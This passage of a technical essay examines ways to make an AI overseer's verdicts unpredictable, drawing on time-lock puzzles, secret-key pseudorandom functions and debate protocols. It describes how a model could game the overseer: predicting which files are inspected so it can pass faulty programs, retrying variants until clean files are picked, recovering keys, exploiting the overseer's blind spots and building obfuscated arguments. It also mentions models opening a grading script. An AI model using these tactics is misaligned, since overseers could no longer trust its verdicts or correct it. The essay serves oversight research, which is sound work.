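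The 1996 paper stated only that its authors knew no obvious way to speed up repeated squaring with more processors. Rotem and Segev's *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring* later proved a stronger result for a restricted class of programs, which may add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare numbers modulo *n* but may not look at their digits. Any such program that saves even one round of arithmetic, with a non-negligible chance of being right, yields a fast way to factor *n*. This holds even if the program does some of its computation in advance and uses many processors.

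The reason is roughly that *t* squarings turn *x* into *x* to the power 2ᵗ, while one round of arithmetic can at most double the highest power in a formula. A program that uses fewer than *t* rounds must therefore compute a different formula. If that formula still gives the right answer for many random values of *x*, then the difference between the two formulas is zero modulo *n* for those values, which is enough to find the factors of *n*.

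Real programs can look at digits, which sometimes helps. The Jacobi symbol of a number modulo *n* is 1 or −1 for nearly every number. It is easy to compute from the digits but as hard as factoring to compute without them. Rotem and Segev also prove that a restricted program with too few rounds can't tell the result of repeated squaring from a random number. Anyone who can see the digits can do better by computing the Jacobi symbol, which is always 1 for the result because the result is a square, but is −1 about half the time for a random number. An overseer should therefore hash the result before using it to make a choice.

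Katz, Loss and Xu proved a similar theorem for programs that may look at digits but must show the series of multiplications that produced their output. For these programs too, any speed-up is as hard as factoring. A program under neither restriction might still find a shortcut, and both theorems give no assurance if factoring turns out to be easy.

### Results that others can check

A verifiable delay function adds a short proof that lets anyone quickly confirm the result, and only one result can pass the check. Boneh and colleagues explain the purpose with a lottery whose winning number depends on which share prices rose that day. A trader who could nudge ten prices just before the market closed could compare 1,024 possible draws and pick the best. If computing the draw takes an hour of successive steps, the market closes before the trader knows which trades to make.

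Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, built a verifiable delay function from a version with a private shortcut. The version with the shortcut would suit an overseer, who could get the result quickly, while an outsider could still check that the overseer hadn't made it up.

Proofs of sequential work, which are loosely related to time-lock puzzles, show that someone has carried out a long chain of steps, but one valid output can easily be altered into many others that also pass. If an AI supplied the output that determined which part of its work the overseer would inspect, it could choose a version that selected a harmless part.

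### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when someone solved a puzzle Rivest had set. The puzzle, LCS35, was supposed to take another 35 years. Rivest described how he chose its length in a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, or 94.6 billion in the first year, and assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that. This gave about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken about 850 years at the 1999 speed.

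Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished solving the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor, and a free library for arithmetic on large numbers. The computation took three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to the CSAIL announcement. The shorter time implies about 780,000 squarings a second, four times the speed that Rivest's assumptions implied for 2034.

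A second team finished on 10 May, after two months of computing. It included Simon Peffers and Erdinç Öztürk, who had designed a new squaring algorithm. The team ran the algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular task, and averaged about 15 million squarings a second, nearly 20 times Fabrot's speed.

No known method skips any of the squarings. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion of them "remains unbroken", but that each one had become much faster to compute than he predicted. An overseer that relies on such a puzzle can therefore be fairly confident about the number of steps, but much less confident about how long they take. Under a penalty on computation, a predictor with a better squaring algorithm might be penalized much less per squaring than the designer assumed.

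ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that Rivest set a replacement puzzle that year with a 3,072-bit *n* and 2⁵⁶ squarings. That is about 900 times as many squarings as the previous puzzle required. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years. At the FPGA team's speed it would take about 150 years, not counting the extra time needed to square longer numbers.

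### Attacks on the alternatives

Other candidates have done worse. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a slow function based on taking square roots modulo a prime *p*. Anyone can reduce the exponent modulo *p* − 1, so the function takes at most roughly as many steps as *p* has bits, and a long delay needs an enormous prime. Later designs chained many short root extractions together. In 2024 Alex Biryukov, Ben Fisch and colleagues showed that parallel processors could speed up the basic operation in three such designs, Sloth++, VeeDo and MinRoot, which the designers had assumed was impossible.

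A group is a set of elements with an operation such as multiplication, and its order is the number of elements. Rotem, Segev and Shahaf showed in *Generic-Group Delay Functions Require Hidden-Order Groups* that no delay function using only the group's operation can work if an attacker knows the order, as someone who knew the number 60 would in the example. This leaves designers with few options. Abusalah and Avitabile, in *Black-Box Timed Commitments from Time-Lock Puzzles*, call repeated squaring a "security bottleneck" because every known timed commitment (a sealed value that anyone can force open after a set delay) depends on it.

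A large enough quantum computer could factor *n* with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. A predictor could then work out the maker's shortcut and use it on an ordinary computer, though the quantum computer wouldn't do the squarings themselves any faster. This would be a clear case of amortization, because one factorization would work for every later puzzle with the same *n*. Repeated hashing doesn't depend on factoring, so this attack wouldn't work on it.

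Ordinary computers may also be a threat. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the details. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's advice that the weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which don't depend on factoring. The advice still allows RSA, the encryption system that uses the same kind of *n* as the puzzles, as a temporary fallback. But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to include RSA in their plans to replace older systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It would be unwise to rest an oversight scheme on factoring until more is known.

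### Letting a puzzle choose what to check

Suppose an overseer must judge programs of 100 files each but has time to read only twelve files from each. It hashes the program to get a starting number, squares that number a billion times modulo *n*, and hashes the result to pick twelve files, possibly with repeats. It approves the program if it finds no fault in them. Because the overseer knows the factors of *n*, it can pick the files with about 3,000 multiplications, or 4 milliseconds at Fabrot's speed. A predictor without the factors needs about 21 minutes at that speed, and more than a minute at the FPGA team's speed.

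Suppose ten of the files contain faults the overseer would notice on reading them. The twelve picks miss all ten with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. A model that could predict the picks would match every verdict, but in those 28% of cases it would do so by calling a faulty program sound. If it can't predict them, it does best by always answering "faulty", which is true and matches about 72% of the verdicts.

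The puzzle works as a defence here. Predicting the picks would improve the model's score by 0.28 on such programs, but with the earlier penalty of 10⁻¹¹ per step, the penalty outweighs that gain if prediction takes more than 28 billion steps. The overseer can raise the number of squarings above that number with almost no extra work of its own.

The result is different if only one file is faulty. Twelve picks find it about 11% of the time, so a model that always answers "sound" matches 89% of the verdicts without solving anything. Answering honestly becomes the model's best guess only if the overseer reads more than half of the files, and an overseer that can read that many needs the puzzle less.

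The problem is worse if the faults are too subtle for the overseer to notice, which was the original worry about human simulators. The overseer then approves no matter which files are chosen. A model that has learned what the overseer tends to miss can predict the verdict perfectly, because the delay applies only to the choice of files, not to the overseer's judgement of them.

Each question also needs its own puzzle. If the overseer reused a starting number, a predictor could store the resulting list of files, which takes only about 84 bits for twelve picks. Under the standard definition, a new starting number is enough, even with the same *n*. Changing *n* as well would limit the damage if someone factored one value of *n*, or if a model found the factors in a file on the overseer's computer, much as some of the o3 checkpoints opened the grading script.

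If the AI wrote the program, it could also try harmless variations until the puzzle picked files without faults. It would have to wait out the delay on each attempt, like the trader in the lottery example. A neural network with a limited number of layers couldn't do a billion successive squarings in one pass, but an AI agent could run them on an ordinary computer, and a penalty that counts only the network's own steps would not include them.

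The overseer could get most of these benefits more simply by waiting for the answer and then tossing coins to pick the files. No amount of computation would let a model predict the tosses. The puzzle's main advantage over coins is that outsiders can check afterwards that the overseer didn't choose the files to suit itself.

If repeated squaring is as hard as it seems, the choice of files passes tests 1 to 3, though a table containing one prime factor would make it easy to predict. The verdict fails test 3 whenever most choices would lead to the same verdict, and test 4 whenever the overseer can't recognise a fault it is looking at. On test 5, the private shortcut lets the overseer make prediction far more work than honest reporting while doing very little work itself.

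## An overseer with a secret key

Anyone willing to do the squarings can predict the result of a time-lock puzzle, because the modulus and the starting number are public. An overseer could instead withhold information that every predictor needs, which cryptographers call a key. A key can make an output unpredictable even to someone who knows everything else about the procedure.

### Hard to reverse, easy to run

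Building an overseer from a one-way function does not make it hard to predict, because such a function is only hard to invert and a predictor doesn't need to invert it. The predictor is like someone who has a name and looks up the number in a printed phone book, which is quick. Only the reverse search, from number to name, is slow.

Suppose an overseer hashes each program it reviews and reverses its verdict whenever the hash ends in 0. A model that has the program can compute the hash in as few steps as the overseer, so it can predict every reversal, even though nobody knows a fast way to write a program with a particular full hash. If the overseer hashes the program together with a secret 128-bit key, the model lacks one of the inputs. Trying every key would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

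Using a function that is hard to invert isn't enough to make an overseer unpredictable, even when the overseer holds a secret key. RSA encryption has a public function that only the holder of a secret can invert, but multiplying the inverses of two numbers gives the inverse of their product. If an overseer used this inverse to make its choices, anyone who saw its answers for two numbers could work out its answer for their product.

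### Functions that look random without the key

In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to remove all such patterns. The 1986 journal version opens with a challenge from Alan Turing, who had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the program's outputs to predict its output for numbers they hadn't tried.

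A pseudorandom function makes this challenge precise. It is a family of functions, one for each key of *k* bits, and anyone with a key can quickly compute the corresponding function. An efficient observer without the key can't distinguish the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, even if it chooses the inputs. A truly random function sets each output bit by a separate coin toss. Using one would be impractical, because storing a one-bit output for each 128-bit input would take 3.4 × 10³⁸ bits.

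The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Here it doubles the length of the seed. To answer the question 101, the overseer:

1. runs the generator on the key and keeps the right half of the output, because the first bit is 1;
2. runs the generator on that half and keeps the left half, because the second bit is 0;
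3. runs it once more and keeps the right half, which is the answer.

A 128-bit question takes 128 runs of the generator, although the tree of possible paths has 2¹²⁸ ends.

To prove that this works, Goldreich and colleagues imagine replacing the tree with random strings one level at a time. The result is the real function when no levels are replaced and a truly random function when all 128 are. If an observer's behaviour differed by 1% between the two, it would differ by at least 1/12,800 between some two neighbouring stages. Those stages differ only in whether certain strings came from the generator or from coin tosses, so the observer would have a way to break the generator. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

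### Why training can't find the key

A method that could learn a pseudorandom function from examples could also tell it from a random one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. The learner is trained on examples from an unknown function, then tested on a new input. If the function is truly random, the learner will guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time. If it did noticeably better on the pseudorandom function, say 51%, repeating the test would reveal which kind of function it was. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to any other efficient method. Goldreich and colleagues let the learner choose its own examples and test input, and it still can't tell the right answer from a random string when shown both.

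With a secret key, the defence depends on a shortcut being hard to find, whereas the earlier cases needed a process with no shortcut at all. The shortcut here is a small, fast program that contains the key and predicts every answer.

Kearns and Valiant extended this to much simpler functions in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). They treat an eavesdropper as a learner. The encryption program is public, so the eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages and try to learn decryption from the resulting pairs of scrambled and original text. A method that succeeded would break the system. They found decryption tasks that finite automata, logical formulas and simplified neural networks with few layers can carry out. No efficient method can learn all the functions in any one of these classes, even slightly better than guessing, unless it can also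 break RSA or solve related problems such as factoring. A small network can therefore behave in ways that a much larger network would not learn from examples.

Networks still learn a great deal in practice. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn every function a small circuit computes. These methods succeed on functions with patterns they can find, and a human reviewer's habits probably have such patterns. The theorems therefore guarantee unpredictability only for the part of a verdict that comes from the key.

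### The best guess is the average verdict

To see what a key does to training, suppose a model, the student, gives a probability *p* that the overseer will call a program sound. Take a group of programs that the student can't tell apart, of which the overseer calls a share *m* sound. Under squared loss, the student's penalty is the square of the gap between *p* and the verdict, counting "sound" as 1 and "faulty" as 0. Its average is

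*m*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *m*)*p*² = (*p* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The last term doesn't depend on the student, so the best choice is *p* = *m*, the average verdict. Most language models train on log loss, whose average penalty, −*m* log *p* − (1 − *m*) log(1 − *p*), is also smallest at *p* = *m*.

Suppose half the programs are sound and the overseer first judges all of them correctly. It then uses its key to turn each program into a number from 0 to 999, and reverses the verdict if the number is below 100. About 10% of the final verdicts are wrong, and nobody can tell which without the key.

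| What the student does | Average squared loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the program and always says 50% | 0.25 |
| States the truth with full confidence | 0.10 |
| States the truth with 90% confidence | 0.09 |
| Predicts every reversal | 0 |

Only a student with the key can get the score in the last row. If an efficient student without the key scored noticeably below 0.09 on new programs, we could use its score to distinguish the keyed function from a random one. The best strategy available to it is therefore to work out the truth and report it with 90% confidence. A student that can't model the errors becomes less confident, but it doesn't learn anything false from them.

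In the first example with a penalty on computation, fully simulating the overseer scored better than honesty when only 2% of verdicts were wrong. Here 10% are wrong, but honesty still scores best because no rival strategy can predict which ones with a feasible amount of computation. This agrees with the experiments in which students copied a supervisor's systematic errors but not random ones. A large network can still memorise the reversed verdicts it sees in training, but this won't help it with new programs.

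The overseer needs more data as a result. If a share *f* of the verdicts is reversed, spotting a pattern takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% no number of examples is enough, because the verdicts carry no information about the programs. Kearns and Valiant describe the same effect in the one-time pad, a perfectly secure code that reverses each bit of a message according to a coin toss.

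### Sixty per cent wrong in one kind of program

Suppose instead that the overseer is unreliable on programs that do several things at once, which make up 5% of the total. The key now reverses 60% of the overseer's verdicts on these programs and 10% on the rest. As before, nobody without the key can predict an individual reversal. But a student can easily recognise these programs, so it can learn a separate average for them.

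| Kind of program | Verdicts reversed | Best probability of "sound" if sound | Best probability of "sound" if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Does several things at once | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On the second kind, the student does best by working out the truth and reporting the opposite. A student that stated the truth with 90% confidence there would have an average loss of 0.49, against 0.24 for one that learned to report the opposite. To learn this, the student needed only the rate at which the key reversed verdicts and didn't have to predict which ones it would reverse.

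A student that couldn't recognise these programs would see only the overall 12.5% error rate, and would give the true answer everywhere with 87.5% confidence. Improving the student can therefore make its answers less honest.

Adding more keyed reversals doesn't solve this. If the overseer's own error rate in some category is *e* and the key independently reverses a share *f* of its verdicts, the combined error rate *e*′ satisfies

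1 − 2*e*′ = (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 2*f*)

A key can't hide a systematic error if *f* is below one half, because *e*′ is then above one half exactly when *e* is. The key brings the student's confidence closer to 50% but doesn't change which answer the student prefers. If the overseer always misses a certain kind of fault and the key reverses 10% of the overseer's verdicts, the student will call programs with that fault sound with 90% confidence.

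A key is more useful for choosing which programs to review. Suppose the overseer also has a slow but reliable review that it can run on only 1% of programs. If it chose the longest 1%, a student could learn to be honest only about long programs. If it uses the key to choose, the student can't distinguish the reviewed programs from the others. The developer can then train only on the verdicts from those reviews. But this works only if a reliable review exists, because the review, not the key, makes the verdicts correct.

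The overseer could instead make this choice by tossing coins, as happens in proofs that rely on asking a prover fresh random questions. Goldreich and colleagues give two practical reasons to prefer a key. Reviewers in different places who share a 128-bit key will treat the same program the same way without consulting one another, and none of them has to record past choices. Someone who submits a program twice also gets the same result twice, but they could still submit nine trivially different versions and take the majority verdict. If 10% of verdicts are reversed at random, that majority would match the overseer's unaltered opinion more than 99.9% of the time, including where that opinion is mistaken.

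### Tables for finding a key

A predictor that finds the key can predict every reversal in very few steps. It could try all *N* possible keys, which takes about *N* steps for each key it attacks. Or it could list every key's output in advance, which takes *N* entries of storage but makes each attack almost immediate. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between these extremes that works on any one-way function.

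The attacker fixes one question in advance. Let *f* be the function that takes a key, computes the output that key produces on the question, and trims the output to the length of a key. The attacker picks a random key and applies *f* repeatedly, each time to the previous result, to form a long chain. It stores only the first and last values, then starts another chain.

When the overseer later answers the fixed question under its real key, the attacker trims the answer and applies *f* repeatedly until it reaches a stored last value. It then goes back to the first value of that chain and applies *f* from there. The value just before the trimmed answer is usually the key. Sometimes the match is a false alarm because another chain has merged with the real one, but the attacker can check each candidate key and keep searching.

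Merging limits the size of a table, because two chains that meet stay together from then on. Hellman shows that a table of *m* chains with *t* steps each has little overlap as long as *mt*² is no more than about *N*. Larger tables mostly repeat themselves, so he uses many small ones and trims the output differently for each, which keeps chains in different tables from staying merged. In a trial with 1,024 keys, 20 tables of ten chains each covered 81.3% of the keys, close to the 80.7% he predicted.

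For *N* = 2⁶⁰, the attacker can use 2²⁰ tables, each with 2²⁰ chains of 2²⁰ steps:

| Stage | Amount | In practical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, done once | 2⁶⁰ steps | 37 years for one processor core at a billion steps a second, or two weeks for a thousand |
| Storage | 2⁴⁰ pairs | About 16 terabytes |
| Search for each key | 2⁴⁰ steps | About 18 minutes on one core |

This finds a little over half of all keys, and a few times as many tables would find nearly all of them. The work is amortized twice, because the same tables can be used for any key the overseer might choose, and a single search for that key is enough for every verdict made under it. For DES, the 56-bit American encryption standard of the time, Hellman estimated that the method would reduce the cost of finding a key from about $5,000 to about $10.

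If the overseer's key produces only one bit per question, the attacker would need the overseer's responses to at least 60 fixed questions and would have to know which verdicts were reversed. Changing the key every week would not protect against the tables, but a longer key would. With a 128-bit key, preparing the tables takes 2¹²⁸ steps and each search takes about 2⁸⁵. The overseer could also make tables prepared earlier useless by mixing a new public random string into the function for each training run.

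### Five possible worlds

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard it is to solve problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Mathematicians have not ruled out any of the five.

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP is easy |
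| Heuristica | Some are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average |
| Pessiland | Some are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists too |

A keyed overseer can work only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In Pessiland, hard problems are common but nobody can generate one together with its solution, so an overseer couldn't set a puzzle whose answer only it knew.

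One-way functions are also necessary for this kind of unpredictability. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that one-way functions exist exactly when "universal extrapolation" is infeasible, as Liu and Pass (2020) recount in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Universal extrapolation is the task of taking the first part of any fast random process's output and continuing it with the right probabilities. If there were no one-way functions, a fast learner could read a record of questions and verdicts from any fast overseer and continue it about as well as a learner with unlimited time. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) notes that researchers have therefore come to see Pessiland as a "wonderland for learning".

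Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if one natural problem, computing a string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, is mildly hard on average. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within a set number of steps. A million zeros have a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. "Mildly hard on average" means that every efficient method gets the length wrong for at least a small share of random strings, such as one in *n*² for strings of *n* bits.

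One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a length and a program, cuts the program to that length, runs it, and outputs the length and the result. Anyone who could invert this function could find the shortest program for a string by trying each length in turn, starting from the smallest. So if finding the length of the shortest program is hard, the function is hard to invert.

The other direction uses a pseudorandom generator. Its output always has a short program, consisting of the generator and the seed, while a random string almost never does. A method that computed the complexity of every string could tell the two apart. But a method that is only usually right might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, which are normally a tiny fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness.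 Its outputs are then common enough that the method can't fail on most of them.

Their theorem still assumes hardness on average. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes a later result by Shuichi Hirahara that assumes only that NP is hard in the worst case. Under that assumption, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating a related measure of complexity is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that the approximation is that hard. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) shows that ruling out a version of Heuristica for a larger class of problems is equivalent to finding a certain conversion between two worst-case problems about complexity. These results narrow down what a proof would have to do, but Heuristica and Pessiland both remain possible.

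### What AI systems have found in existing ciphers

In practice, an overseer would use a standard cipher and trust it because past attacks on it have failed. The obvious choice is AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. They also significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither result affects systems in use.

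In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses, which they had found separately, in cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

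The two companies also distinguish these findings from Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. That work gives no practical way to break the standards, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the work left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

None of this is known to threaten a keyed overseer that uses full AES. If the undisclosed weaknesses are in elliptic curves, as Valsorda inferred, they affect public-key systems, which such an overseer doesn't need. But experts missed these weaknesses for years before AI systems found them, and the overseer's function would have to withstand AI systems too. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented pseudorandom functions, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such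 testing makes cryptography stronger. An overseer would benefit only if its developers could replace a weakened function quickly and discard the verdicts that relied on it.

If one-way functions exist and the key is long and stays secret, the keyed choice passes tests 1 to 3. It also passes test 5, because it takes the overseer very few steps. It fails test 4, because the key hides only the errors the overseer adds on purpose, and a student can still learn where the overseer's own judgement is usually wrong.

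## Debate before a limited judge

Debate might make verdicts unpredictable through the question itself, whereas a secret key does so by adding something unrelated to the question. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge with much less computing power decides which won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI on questions that people can't answer or check alone. They also proved a theorem that seems to give an overseer what it needs, a verdict that takes little work to reach but is extremely hard to predict.

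### One path through a game tree

In the basic game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess, and a debater who switches to another line loses. The judge therefore doesn't have to hear every argument. Suppose Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The debate stays on the passport and never covers the beaches or the weather.

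A small game shows why one line of play can be enough. Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again, and each move is left or right. The judge can see who won any finished game.

| Alice's first move | Bob's move | If Alice then goes left | If Alice then goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Left | Right | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| Right | Left | Bob wins | Alice wins |
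| Right | Right | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Alice can force a win by starting with right, because she then has a winning reply to either of Bob's moves. If she starts with left, Bob goes right and wins whatever she does next. Working this out means going through the branches, but if both players are perfect, the judge can watch one game, such as right, left, right, and see that Alice won. A game of 100 moves has about 10³⁰ possible endings, and the judge would still check only one.

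Every problem in PSPACE, the class limited by memory but not by time, can be written as such a game. Irving and colleagues conclude that each of these problems has a fast judge for which the debater with the right answer wins if both sides play optimally. The number of moves grows only polynomially with the question's length. Without debaters, a fast judge could answer only questions in P, or those in NP if a single AI supplied solutions for it to check.

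Counting primes is one of their examples. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half, which has only two. Alice divides her three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the upper half. After two more rounds she is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, this would take about 100 rounds, and the judge would still make only one check.

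### What predicting the verdict involves

By the theorem, a model that could tell from the question alone who would win under best play could solve any problem in PSPACE. Predicting the verdict is therefore PSPACE-hard. If P and PSPACE differ, as theorists believe, no fast predictor is right on every question.

But when both debaters play optimally, the judge's verdict is true, so the theorem implies that reporting honestly is just as hard as predicting the judge. A model that predicts these verdicts also does nothing wrong, because it would be telling the truth.

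Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the verdict may be wrong. However, a debater wins by choosing statements that the judge will accept, so training it to win also trains it to predict the verdict. Irving and colleagues note that after training there is no need to hold the debate, because the model can just state the answer it would have defended. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, much as a game-playing network can learn to assess a position without playing out the rest of the game.

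In the original plan, they also suggest saving people's time by training another model to predict how the judge would rule on a finished debate. They expect this model to need less ability than the debaters, since judging is easier than debating. The model needs a transcript, but a debater trained by playing against itself can produce both sides of one.

The theorem also covers only the worst case. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

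### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played both the debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were false but neither side knew which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, so they can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's proof that the test works.

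A judge might learn to distrust this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano were more worried about ordinary physics questions, because they could build such arguments for every one they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and continue until they are either defending something true or have enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side.

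An overseer's verdict can be easy to predict even if nobody can out-argue the overseer. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater can only pick a step at random for the judge to check. The judge finds the mistake 0.1% of the time, so a model that always predicts "the argument stands" is right 99.9% of the time. The false step is hard to find, but the model can predict the verdict without finding it.

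Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a developer can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which have a written proof that a fast randomized procedure can check. They add that if the proof is short enough to check this way, the debaters could write it all out and have a model trained to imitate a human check every step.

### Checking one step of a written argument

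Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscated arguments by requiring the whole argument in writing. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of an agreed procedure, some of which depend on what a person would judge.
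2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

For a procedure of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time of order *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large *T* becomes. Competition between debaters is essential because the strongest theorems about a single prover do not hold when the procedure depends on human judgements that nobody can write as code.

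People don't always give the same answer, so another version uses probabilities. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. She and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together set the bit with that probability, so neither debater controls the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step. The judge then collects many human answers about that step and compares them with the probability Alice stated. In one example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and says there is a 75% chance that a person will find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob objects, Alice wins as long as the share of people who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

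Tiny errors could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that if the probabilities of the human answers shift slightly, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* times the largest of those changes. The judge then needs a number of human answers that grows as *K*² but doesn't depend on *T*, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Because the constants are large, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers about the disputed step even when *K* is 1.

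Alice can state these probabilities only if she can predict what people will say. In the theory, debaters can consult human judgement as often as they like, but in training they predict it from what they have already learned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be too generous in assuming that debaters can simulate human judgement very accurately on any question. The protocol therefore needs the judge's individual answers to be easy to predict, which conflicts with making the overseer unpredictable.

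### Estimating where a flaw might be

Writing everything out is a serious restriction, since the attraction of debate was that it could examine one small part of a huge argument. Prover-estimator debate tries to recover this advantage. In it, Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is, not find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects a 2025 version whose main theorem contained an error.

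1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. A random draw from these sets a provisional answer to each, and together they imply an answer to the larger claim.
4. Alice gains if the implied answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs the other way.
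5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process on it. At the last level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part the same way, his estimate for the next part she picks is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

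The same treatment would defeat a sound argument whose ten parts must all be true, because Bob could cast a little doubt on each part without being far wrong about any of them. Honest arguments therefore must be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has probability at most *ε* of being wrong, the larger answer has probability at most ρ*ε* of being wrong. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10. The error in the 2025 version came from defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each answer.

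If the debate has *d* levels, and Alice can answer every smaller claim in a stable argument, honesty earns her an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. The other half of the theorem limits what lying can earn. For any strategy of Alice's, some strategy of Bob's keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

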